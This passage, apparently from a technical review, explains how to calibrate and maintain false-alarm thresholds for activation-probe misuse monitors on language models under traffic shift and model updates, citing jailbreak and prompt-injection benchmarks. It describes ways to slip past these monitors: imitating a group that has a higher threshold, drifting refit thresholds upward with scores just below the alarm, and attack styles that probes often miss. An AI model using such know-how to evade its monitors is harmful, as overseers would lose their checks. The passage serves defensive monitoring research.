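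Angell and colleagues then used such estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. They had a language model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, measured the risk of all 7,725 versions, and predicted the worst risk in a random 70% of them from the other 30%. Their predictions were accurate, but they used the observed distribution of risks without fitting a tail, and they say they did not rely on extreme value limits. The random split also put versions of the same question in both sets, so the test involved little extrapolation.

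An operator can't apply the same formula to benign traffic because P/Q is unknown. A language model assigns a known probability to every answer, but nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular conversation. The operator can instead oversample a known group, such as crime writers, and weight the results by that group's share of traffic. This is importance sampling over groups rather than single conversations, and it requires only the shares.

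## What happens to the false-alarm rate when traffic or the model changes

All the methods so far assume that the benign conversations a monitor scores in use come from the same distribution as the benign sample. But new customers arrive, existing users find new tasks, and the developer updates the model. Statisticians call any resulting change in the distribution of scores a distribution shift. Very low false-alarm rates are especially sensitive to it, and more data from the old traffic doesn't help.

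### The arithmetic of a shift

Suppose the operator in the worked example has estimated everything correctly. Above u = 3.0 the tail is exponential with σ = 0.8, and the alarm threshold of 9.08 gives 1 false alarm in 100,000.

If every benign score then rises by δ, the false-alarm rate grows by a factor of e^(δ/σ). For a rise of 1 logit, that is e^1.25, or about 3.5. If the scores above u spread out instead, so that the scale grows from σ to σ′, the factor is

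(ζ/p)^(1 − σ/σ′).

With σ′ = 1.0 this is 2,000^0.2, or about 4.6.

A new group of harmless users can also raise the false-alarm rate, even if the old conversations stay the same. If the group makes up 0.1% of traffic and 5% of its conversations score above the alarm threshold of 9.08, it adds 5 false alarms per 100,000 conversations.

The table compares the effect on this threshold with the effect on the looser one of 5.40.

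| Change | False alarms per 100,000, threshold 5.40 | False alarms per 100,000, threshold 9.08 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| All scores rise by 1 logit | 350 | 3.5 |
| σ rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 180 | 4.6 |
| New group, 0.1% of traffic | at most 200 | 6 |

A uniform rise multiplies both rates equally, but a wider tail multiplies the false-alarm rate by more the further out the threshold lies. The new group affects the two rates most unequally. If all of its conversations raised an alarm, a rate of 0.1% would only double, but a rate of 1 in 100,000 would increase about a hundredfold.

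A benign sample of ten million conversations from the old traffic would determine the threshold to within about 0.1 logits, but the last column would stay the same. Some of these changes are also hard to notice. A uniform rise of 1 logit would be detectable in the average score of a few hundred new conversations, but the new group would move the average by only about 0.01 logits, even if its conversations scored 10 logits above the others.

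The total variation bound for conformal thresholds is too loose to help much at such low rates. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) adds that using the bound as a guarantee requires a justified upper limit on the total variation distance. A small sample of new traffic is not enough to establish that limit without further assumptions. For one fixed threshold, the bound must also start from that threshold's own false-alarm rate, which may already be above the target.

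### Gao's four benchmarks

Gao tested whether probes that rank examples well also work as alarms with a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. The tests used four benchmarks with different prediction tasks:

- Models Under Pressure, the data of McKenzie and colleagues: is a conversation high-stakes?
- A refusal benchmark: will Llama-3.2-3B refuse a request, judging from its activations before it starts to answer?
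- AgentDojo: will an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B carry out a malicious instruction hidden in the result of a tool it has used?
- ST-WebAgentBench: will an agent fail at a task in SuiteCRM, a web application for managing customer records?

For the two agent benchmarks, Gao fixed the layer, pooling rule, features and threshold procedure before looking at any test results, then used each test set once and kept the failed runs. The other two analyses used fixed data splits but were retrospective, because earlier results on those benchmarks were known. The thresholds came from the ranking rule with 95% confidence, for targets of 5% and 10%. The table gives the results for Gao's main activation probes.

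| Benchmark | Benign calibration units | AUROC | False alarms / recall, 5% target | False alarms / recall, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

The false-alarm rates on the first two benchmarks stayed within their targets, though neither probe reached the 80% recall that Gao required. Removing the test requests that also appeared in the refusal benchmark's training data made little difference. On the remaining 762 requests, the false-alarm rates were 1.8% and 6.4%.

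On AgentDojo, the false-alarm rate at the threshold for the 10% target should have been below 8.9% with 95% confidence, and about 5% on average. Gao could therefore expect about 4 false alarms among the 75 benign test cases, but there were 14. Without a shift, the probability of 14 or more is 0.0017, even allowing for the uncertainty in the threshold.

Gao did not establish what had changed, but the calibration and test cases involved different user tasks, which is a plausible cause. A comparison monitor that used the visible text and tool information instead of activations produced 15 false alarms, so the problem was probably not specific to activations.

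The size of the excess may depend on how many attempts are grouped into a case. In the main test, a case contained up to ten attempts at the same task, and the highest-scoring safe attempt determined whether it counted as a false alarm. When Gao recalibrated a combined text-and-activation monitor for different numbers of attempts, the false-alarm rate was between 10.6% and 11.8% for one, three or five attempts and 20% for ten. Gao made this comparison after the main test, and the versions with fewer than ten attempts had only 34 to 66 benign cases.

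A second AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but missed all 38 unsafe cases at the 5% false-alarm target. At the 10% target, it detected four of them and still raised no false alarms, so its thresholds were, if anything, too high for the test cases.

These test sets are small. The 95% interval for the 18.7% false-alarm rate runs from 10.6% to 29.3%, and detecting none of 38 unsafe cases is consistent with a true recall of up to about 9%. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases, and so labelled the test as having insufficient support. On ST-WebAgentBench, 23 calibration units were too few to set either threshold, so that result provides no evidence about shift.

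### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Beyond AUROC*. They trained linear probes in four open chat models to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied it to 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real user requests. They then reset the threshold using about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts.

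| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat / WildChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | False alarms on ToxicChat, reset threshold | Recall, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% / 23.2% | 95.4% | 4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% / 17.4% | 88.0% | 3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% / 25.6% | 76.5% | 3% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% / 15.2% | 76.5% | 5% | 40.3% |

The Dolly thresholds produced two to five times the intended false-alarm rate. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but the observed rates were higher. For another detector, the team also calibrated thresholds on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, and these produced fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold.

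One likely reason is that the probes' training data included other Dolly prompts. The probes had learned to give similar prompts low scores, so the threshold was too low for other prompts. An operator who calibrates on prompts from the same source as the training data could make this mistake even if no prompt appears in both sets. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

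The Dolly thresholds had also made the probes look far better than they were. Once Tehabsim and colleagues controlled false alarms on real prompts, average recall over twelve kinds of attack fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. With a 1% false-alarm target, average recall was between 19% and 42%.

A monitor can still separate benign from harmful inputs after a change in traffic, even if its alarm threshold no longer works. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes this in a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector distinguished triggered from ordinary queries across four kinds of task, but the scores of ordinary queries varied with the kind of task.

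The false-alarm rate can also rise after a calibration run with no false alarms. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), monitors based on text similarity raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. If the replies were independent, that result would suggest false-alarm rates below about 1.5%. On harmless replies to new request templates with new source formats, the monitors flagged 15 of 192 (8%) for one model and 69 of 192 (36%) for the other.

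All of these tests used target false-alarm rates of 1% or higher. A shift that widens the tail or brings in a new group would multiply a rate of 1 in 100,000 by more than it would multiply a rate of 5%.

### Shifts that lower the rate

Reflection AI's cyber probe showed errors in both directions. Alfano and colleagues set its thresholds on 3,846 benign validation conversations and kept them fixed for every later test.

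| Benign test data | Flagged, 1% setting | Flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3,454 conversations from the same sources as the validation data | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| 3,217 ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| 750 single questions about security | 2.00% | 5.73% |

On conversations similar to the validation data, the false-alarm rate was almost exactly the target. On ordinary coding sessions, the probe raised about a tenth of the planned false alarms, even though some sessions were more than a million tokens long. The validation data deliberately included many harmless conversations that resembled attacks, which are rare in ordinary programming. On the security questions, the 1% setting produced twice its target rate of false alarms, though this amounts to 15 flagged questions.

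An operator whose traffic was mostly ordinary coding would have room to lower this probe's thresholds considerably and catch more harmful conversations.

Even the 5.44% is an average over sources with very different false-alarm rates. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of benign synthetic conversations, 6.9% of those from real deployment, 9.6% of those from one outside vendor and 19.3% of those from another. The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. If the mix of sources changed, the overall rate would change even if the scores within each source stayed the same.

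*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives a similar result for a probe on ordinary text. On the Pile, a large collection of training text, 10% of scores exceeded the threshold. That rate stayed the same on other Pile text, but fell to 3.8% on answers full of numbers and rose to 12.7% on chat instructions.

### Longer contexts and text from other models

Context length can change the false-alarm rate even when the requests stay the same. When Kramár and colleagues added whole code repositories to harmless requests from their short test set, false alarms from the Gemini probe that sums 20 separate maxima rose from about 1% to 82%. We would expect a rise of this size if each long prompt contained about 150 independent chances of a false alarm.

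The attention probe had missed most attacks in long prompts. After training on long prompts, it missed only 1.34% of those attacks and raised false alarms on 1.17% of the harmless prompts. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The team preferred to change the pooling rule, which gave similar results without long training examples.

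Changes other than length also affected the false-alarm rate. On harmless conversations that discussed security over several turns, a linear probe with an exponential moving average raised false alarms 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the same kind of probe with a simple mean and 11% for the probe the team selected. A pooling rule that works under one kind of shift may therefore fail under another.

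A shift can also come from a change in who wrote the text. Researchers often train probes on off-policy data, meaning replies that the monitored model did not write. Alfano and colleagues, for example, used some conversations generated by other models and ran them through the monitored model to get the activations. Gao took the refusal benchmark from *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2025), a paper that tested probes under this kind of change.

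A model's activations depend on the whole text before each token, and another model's replies may contain wording that the monitored model would rarely choose. Benign scores on those replies could differ from scores on the monitored model's own replies, even when the subject is the same. The safest benign sample therefore contains replies written by the monitored model. Who wrote the replies matters less for a probe that reads only the user's request.

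### Updates to the monitored model

Updating the language model can change the monitor's scores even if the traffic stays the same. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) points out, for factory inspection, that a threshold based on order statistics is valid only while the scoring pipeline stays fixed. For an activation monitor, that pipeline includes the language model.

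Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and updated the models. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes conversations, detecting personal information, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The two main kinds of update were quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that learns a small correction to the weights.

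| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% |

After fine-tuning, 13.75% of the probes had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan had defined in advance as unusable. Quantization made none of the 840 probes unusable. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all the updates, 57% of them lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 8% of probes for unsafe requests. Two of the fine-tuning runs had trained the models to remove personal information, which may explain part of this difference.

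These figures do not show how often the old thresholds would raise false alarms, because AUROC and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate stay the same when every score rises by the same amount. If an update shifts the average activations by Δ, the scores of a linear probe with weights w shift by w·Δ on average, while the old threshold stays fixed. The good results for quantization therefore do not justify keeping an old threshold without checking it.

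Duan also found a cheap repair for the ranking. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and fit a matrix A that converts the new activations h′ into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then computes

s = w·(A h′) + b.

In a separate test, 111 of 216 combinations of probe and update needed repair, and this method repaired them all. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. That standard is reasonable for ranking but weak for rare false alarms. The test sets also had at most about 150 benign prompts, too few to show what happened in the far tail. A matrix that works well for typical activations may still be wrong for the few that produce the highest scores.

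After a model update, the operator should set the threshold again whether or not the probe needed repair. This is easier than dealing with new traffic because the operator can run the stored benign conversations through the new model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* got average false-alarm rates close to the target this way. If the probe also reads the model's replies, the new model has to generate new replies, and people have to check the highest-scoring ones.

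### Separate thresholds for known groups

If shifts come mainly from changes in the mix of traffic, the operator can give each group its own threshold. Let w_g be the share of benign traffic in group g and t_g its threshold. If the false-alarm rate in every group is at most p, then

Σ w_g·P(S > t_g | group g) ≤ p

for any mix of groups, so the shares can change freely. A single threshold has no such protection, and it can also conceal an uneven burden. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all benign cases at the 5% setting. Both of them came from the part of the benchmark that simulates the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

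Alfano and colleagues used separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies. They first set the two thresholds to flag equal shares of benign request chunks and benign reply chunks. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until at most the target share of benign conversations raised an alarm. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 10.5% of benign request chunks and 10.9% of benign reply chunks in the test data, so the two rates stayed nearly equal.

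Requests and replies are plentiful and easy to tell apart, but most other groups are small and hard to distinguish. In a sample of 50,000 conversations, a group with a 2% share has 1,000, of which 20 lie above the group's own 98th percentile. With 20 Conversations above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.22, seven times the value in the worked example. Gao did not attempt separate guarantees for the parts of AgentDojo because several had too few cases.

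The monitor must also recognise which group a conversation belongs to while the conversation is still running. If one group has a higher threshold, an attacker has a reason to imitate that group's conversations, for instance by claiming to write crime novels. Separate thresholds don't help when a group appears that nobody anticipated, or when something changes within a group.

### Reweighting the old sample

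Collecting a new sample can take a long time. Covariate reweighting uses the old one instead, but counts each conversation according to how common its kind has become. Let x stand for features such as subject, language and length. The weight of conversation i is

wᵢ = (share of new traffic with features xᵢ) / (share of old traffic with features xᵢ),

and the estimated false-alarm rate at threshold t is the total weight of the benign conversations above t, divided by the total weight of all of them. Pasche and colleagues did something similar for the river Aare when they gave more weight to days from the same season.

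The method assumes that conversations with the same features still have the same distribution of scores. Even if that holds, weighting reduces the amount of usable information. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², is a common measure of how much remains.

Suppose security conversations grow from 1% to 10% of benign traffic. Each security conversation in the old data then gets a weight of 10, and each of the rest gets 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. If 100 of the 1,000 exceedances in the worked example concern security, the effective number of exceedances falls to about 310.

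The method fails closer to the alarm threshold. The sample should have about five conversations above 7.24. If one of them concerns security, it carries nearly three quarters of their total weight, so the estimated false-alarm rate depends mostly on that one conversation. The sample will usually have no conversations above 9.08, and the weighted estimate is then zero whatever the weights are.

An operator can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the weighted excesses, which avoids the estimate of zero but relies on the smaller effective number of exceedances. Weighting also can't make up for a group of conversations that is missing from the old sample. The operator has to estimate the weights too, and the largest weights, which go to kinds of conversation that used to be rare, are the least certain.

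### Letting the tail depend on the conversation

A tail model with covariates lets the fitted distribution vary with features of the conversation. Because ξ is hard to estimate, the usual compromise is to share one value of ξ across all conversations and let the scale and the chance of exceeding u vary:

ln σ(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

With ξ = 0, the alarm threshold becomes

t(x) = u + σ(x)·ln(ζ(x)/p).

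If coding conversations have σ = 0.8 and security conversations have σ = 1.0, both with ζ = 0.02, the thresholds for 1 false alarm in 100,000 are 9.08 and 10.60. The statistical model pools information about ξ across the groups, so it needs less data than a separate fit for each. It can also use a continuous feature such as length without dividing conversations into ranges.

However, the model already extrapolates the tail to unobserved scores, and it may now also have to extrapolate σ(x) to unobserved feature values. A trend fitted to conversations of up to 221,000 tokens, the longest in Alfano and colleagues' data, could be badly wrong for a coding session of a million tokens. The model has no fitted coefficient for a new kind of user. It also assumes that all conversations share the same ξ. If ξ is actually 0.1 for security conversations but the shared estimate is zero, their false-alarm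 rate would be about seven times a target of 1 in 100,000.

### Recalibrating on new traffic

The most reliable remedy is to collect a fresh benign sample and set the threshold again. In Tehabsim and colleagues' experiment, this brought the linear probes' false-alarm rates back to within 5% or close to it. But it also showed that their recall was low, which a new threshold cannot fix. If benign and harmful scores now overlap more, the operator needs a better probe.

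Recalibrating for a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data and checking time. Even with a tail model, the operator in the worked example would need 50,000 new conversations each time and about 50 hours to check the 1,000 that score above u, at three minutes each.

An operator who has reason to think ξ has not changed can keep the old value and re-estimate only u and σ. With ξ fixed at zero, about 5,000 new conversations, of which 100 exceed the new u, give a false-alarm rate within a factor of about 4.5 of the target in 95% of samples. This is nearly as precise as estimating all three parameters from 50,000 conversations. The method would work well for a uniform rise in scores or a wider tail, but not for the new group in the table, because 5,000 conversations would include only about five from that group and probably none scoring above 9.08.

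Choosing the sampling period involves a similar compromise, because six months of traffic gives a larger sample than one week, but much of it may be out of date. Recalibration also comes after the shift, so the monitor will run at the wrong false-alarm rate for some time.

An operator can allow for modest changes in advance by raising the threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 10.08 would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1 in 100,000 even if every score rose by the same amount, up to 1 logit. Until then, the rate would be about 0.3 in 100,000, and the monitor would miss any harmful conversation that scores between 9.08 and 10.08. To cover a change in σ from 0.8 to 1.0, the threshold would have to be 10.60. The operator can't calculate a margin for a group of users who have not yet arrived, because it has no scores for them.

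## Running the threshold and weighing missed detections

Once a monitor is scoring live traffic, its alarms are the best evidence of its real false-alarm rate, and the false ones are easy to count because somebody can read every alarm. Missed detections are much harder to count because nobody reads the conversations that raise no alarm, so an operator can easily keep false alarms rare without noticing how much harm the monitor misses.

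### Counting false alarms

A service with a million benign conversations a day and a target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 should have about 10 false alarms a day. If conversations are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of 15 or more false alarms in a day is then 8%, the probability of 20 or more is 0.3%, and the probability of 25 or more is about 5 in 100,000. A count of 25 is therefore strong evidence that the true rate is above the target. Smaller excesses take longer to detect. For example, a rate 50% above the target would produce about 105 false alarms in a week instead of 70, and a weekly total that high is about as unlikely at the target rate as 25 in one day.

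A high false-alarm count can come from sampling error in setting the threshold rather than a change in traffic. In the worked example, that error alone could make the true false-alarm rate four times the target from the start. A service of this size can measure its real rate to within about 12% in a week, from about 70 false alarms. A service with 10,000 conversations a day would need about two years to count that many.

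The Poisson calculation gives too many warnings when false alarms come in clusters. Suppose they arrive in groups of five, perhaps because automated jobs send near-identical prompts, with two groups a day on average. The mean is still 10 alarms a day, but five groups are enough to reach 25, and five or more groups arrive on 5% of days. The operator would get a false warning about once every three weeks. Counting each user or job once solves most of this problem.

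The count must also exclude true alarms. Suppose the monitor normally raises 10 false alarms and 8 true ones a day. If a wave of attacks adds 15 more true ones, the total rises from 18 to 33 while the false-alarm rate stays the same. An operator who looks only at the total might raise the threshold during the attack. Reviewers need to label each alarm true or false. If there are too many to read, they can label a random half and expect to find about 5 false ones a day.

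The operator also needs to know how many conversations the monitor scored. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software for running probes on live traffic. In its default background mode, an overloaded probe drops activations to avoid slowing the model. If a probe can block replies, the operator chooses whether a reply continues or stops when the probe times out. Heavy traffic could therefore lower the alarm count, or stop replies for reasons unrelated to their scores.

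### Checking every day

Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false warning. A test with a 1% chance of a false warning each day has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 days. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that avoids this. The method is meant to detect when an autonomous agent's environment no longer matches the model used to verify the agent's safety, but it also works for alarm counts.

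The operator can test the claim that the rate is on target by making hypothetical bets against it. They start with a wealth of 1 and stake all of it every day, at odds that give no profit on average if the claim is true. In that case, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check the wealth as often as they like and issue a warning when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false warning.

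For false alarms, a suitable bet multiplies the wealth each day by

c^X · e^(−(c − 1)λ),

where X is the day's count, λ is the expected count and c is the increase the operator wants to detect. With λ = 10 and c = 1.5, a day with 10 false alarms multiplies the wealth by 0.39, a day with 15 by 2.95, and a day with 25 by 170. If the true rate rises to 15 a day, the wealth roughly triples each day and reaches 20 in about three days. If the true rate is below 10, the bet loses on average, so the 5% limit still holds.

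Kurečka and colleagues average the wealth from many different bets, so the operator doesn't have to guess c correctly, and the guarantee still holds. In 925 tests across 23 environments, this approach generally detected mismatches sooner than earlier monitors.

This kind of test reacts slowly after a long quiet period. After a month of ordinary days, the wealth would be below a trillionth, and if false alarms then rose to 15 a day, it would take almost another month to make up the loss. The classic remedy, CUSUM, resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, but with a limit of 1,000, the average wait for a false warning is still at least 1,000 days. The test would detect the increase in about six days.

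Clustering can break the guarantee. With the groups of five, the bet's average payoff is about 3,600 instead of 1, so the operator should count groups here too.

### SPOT and DSPOT

An operator could also let an algorithm adjust the threshold continuously. The best-known method comes from Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*. Their algorithm SPOT (streaming peaks over threshold) works as follows:

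1. Take an initial batch of about 1,000 values, set the fitting threshold u at the 98th percentile, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, and calculate the alarm threshold t with the usual formula.
2. If a new value is above t, raise an alarm and leave the value out of the model.
3. If it is between u and t, add its excess to the stored ones, refit σ and ξ, and recalculate t.
4. If it is below u, only add one to the total number of observations.

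The fitting threshold u never changes. The initial fit uses only about 20 excesses, so the standard error of ξ starts at about 0.22 and falls as more excesses arrive.

SPOT assumes that the values are independent and that their distribution stays the same. A second version, DSPOT, allows for drift by subtracting the average of the last d non-alarming values from each new value and applying SPOT to the differences. For a probe, this would correct a uniform rise in scores but not a wider tail or a new group of users, because these hardly move the average.

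Siffer and colleagues first tested SPOT on normally distributed random numbers with a target alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The average error in the threshold shrank as more values arrived, whatever the size of the initial batch. However, a small error in the threshold can greatly change the alarm rate. At this target, a threshold 5% too low gives about 1.7 times as many alarms as intended. Each run also had 15,000 values, so by the end this target needed little extrapolation.

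In a test on real network traffic, SPOT used the share of connection requests in each 50-millisecond window to detect attackers' scans. With a target false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 windows, it found 86% of the malicious traffic with less than 4% false positives. Those percentages are based on network flows rather than windows, so they can't be used to check whether SPOT met the target.

Siffer and colleagues ran DSPOT on a satellite's magnetic field readings and on the share price of the French electricity company EDF. It flagged the fall in EDF's share price after an explosion at one of its power plants. On the magnetic data, the upper threshold stayed too high after the signal changed, because DSPOT keeps every earlier peak. They suggest keeping only the most recent peaks if this is a problem.

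Later papers have used the method more often than they have tested whether it achieves the promised rate. *Netspot* (Siffer, Termier and colleagues, 2020) presents a network intrusion detector that builds on SPOT and reports that it detects real attacks. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) notes that DSPOT only slightly relaxes the assumption of a stable distribution. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) updates a similar threshold at every time step to detect floods of signalling messages in mobile networks.

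*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's threshold by an extra factor. This may help detection, but the new threshold no longer corresponds to the chosen false-alarm rate. In the worked example, a factor of 1.2 would cut the rate to a tenth of the target.

### The danger of refitting on live traffic

SPOT's update rule is risky for a misuse monitor. It adds scores between u and t to the model as if they were all benign, even when some come from harmful conversations. It also excludes every score above t, so if a new group of harmless users scores above t, SPOT will keep raising false alarms on them.

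Attackers could exploit this by sending conversations that score just below the threshold. Suppose they send 1,000 a day, 0.1% of traffic, that score about 8.8, compared with the worked example's threshold of 9.08. An ordinary day has about 20,000 benign scores above u, with an average excess of 0.80. The attackers' conversations would raise that average to 1.04. Even with ξ fixed at zero, refitting on that day's traffic would raise the threshold to about 10.9, so the attackers' next conversations could score almost 2 logits higher without triggering an alarm.

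Slow changes can have the same effect even without an attacker. If harmful use grows over several months, each refit treats the previous month's level as normal. The false-alarm rate looks stable because the threshold rises with the scores.

Leaving the threshold fixed between scheduled recalibrations is safer. At each recalibration, the new benign sample needs the same checks as the first, and it must include the false alarms that SPOT would leave out. The operator should also compare the new threshold with the original and run a fixed set of known harmful conversations through the monitor to count how many it would miss at the new threshold.

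### What a lower false-alarm rate costs

When the threshold rises from t₁ to t₂, the monitor no longer flags harmful conversations that score between them. The tail of the benign scores determines how far the threshold must rise, but the number of detections lost depends on the distribution of harmful scores. The table uses the thresholds from the worked example and two invented sets of harmful scores, both normally distributed. The narrow set has mean 9 and standard deviation 2, and the wide set has mean 11 and standard deviation 4.

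| Threshold | False alarms a day | Recall, narrow set | Recall, wide set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.40 | 1,000 | 96% | 92% |
| 7.24 | 100 | 81% | 83% |
| 9.08 | 10 | 48% | 68% |
| 10.92 | 1 | 17% | 51% |

The two sets have almost the same recall at 100 false alarms a day, but at one a day the wide set's recall is three times as high. Recall at a convenient false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to recall at a much lower one.

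The table also helps with choosing a target. Suppose there are 10 harmful conversations a day and their scores follow the narrow set. Lowering the threshold from 10.92 to 9.08 adds about 3 false alarms for each extra harmful conversation detected. The next step down adds about 28, and the last about 590. At three minutes per review, each extra detection takes roughly 10 minutes, an hour and a half, or 30 hours of reading, respectively. Thirty hours might be worth it for requests about biological weapons, but probably isn't for most other misuse.

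Operators rarely know the harmful scores well enough to make this calculation precise. In Gao's main test, a probe detected 20 of 38 unsafe cases, which gives a 95% interval for recall of 36% to 69%. That interval includes both 48% and 68%, so 38 cases are too few to distinguish the two sets in the table at a threshold of 9.08. Harmful examples also usually come from hired testers or synthetic data, and real attackers may behave differently.

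Live traffic is of little help in finding missed detections. With 48% recall, the monitor misses about 5 harmful conversations in a million, so a random sample of 10,000 conversations that raised no alarm would contain 0.05 of them on average. Reading the conversations that scored just below the threshold finds more, but it doesn't find the harmful ones with low scores.

A shortage of harmful examples matters less for training a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used as few as one positive example to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on many negative examples instead of an equal number raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 9 percentage points on spam emails and 3 points on dishonesty. On text messages, which the probes had not seen in training, the extra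 negatives lowered recall by 3 points.

Doubling the number of positive spam examples by adding ones written by a language model raised recall by another 10 points, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured this on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. An operator with only five harmful examples could train a probe the same way but could not measure its recall.

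### Recall in recent probe papers

Published recall at low false-alarm rates varies widely. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues and by Tehabsim and colleagues, it ranged from 19% to 43% with a 1% false-alarm target.

The detection rate depends as much on the kind of attack as on the probe. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a 0.7% false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts. It detected 98% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, 91% of plain short attacks and 74% of attacks spread over several turns, but only 58% of short attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

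The choice of benign conversations also matters. He and colleagues tested their probe on two sets of biology-related attacks. They measured performance with log-space AUROC, the area under the ROC curve when the false-alarm rate is plotted on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 10%. This gives low false-alarm rates much more weight than ordinary AUROC does.

| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary AUROC, average of both sets | Log-space, benign chats on any subject | Log-space, benign chats about biology |
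|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 98.2% | 96.0% | 68.3% |
| Kramár and colleagues' design | 95.8% | 93.4% | 19.6% |

The two probes differ by only 2.4 points on ordinary AUROC but by almost 49 points on the hardest comparison. He and colleagues add that their probe still struggles with long professional conversations full of technical terms. These conversations are likely to dominate the benign tail in practice.

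Cunningham and colleagues report the strongest results. Their best probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the attack success rate on a collection of past jailbreak attempts was about 1.4%. The attempts were fixed in advance, so nobody had adapted them to this probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

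### Cascades

With a cascade, the operator doesn't have to choose between high recall and few false alarms at a single threshold. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything at a low threshold and passes suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate classifier. False alarms in the first stage use only some extra compute, so the operator can tolerate many of them.

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two works well because their errors are less alike than those of two separate classifiers.

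The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges led to a refusal. The 0.05% includes true detections, so false alarms were probably somewhat rarer. The table compares this cascade with three earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
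|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest gain is in compute, because the probe lets the first stage run with almost no extra computation. The probe cascade's refusal rate is far below the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 system, but slightly above the rates of the two designs that came just before the probe cascade. The evidence that it is more secure is weaker than it looks in the table. If the probe cascade were as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, testers would have found at most one serious vulnerability about half the time.

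A threshold's refusal rate can also change in production. The team calibrated the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic.

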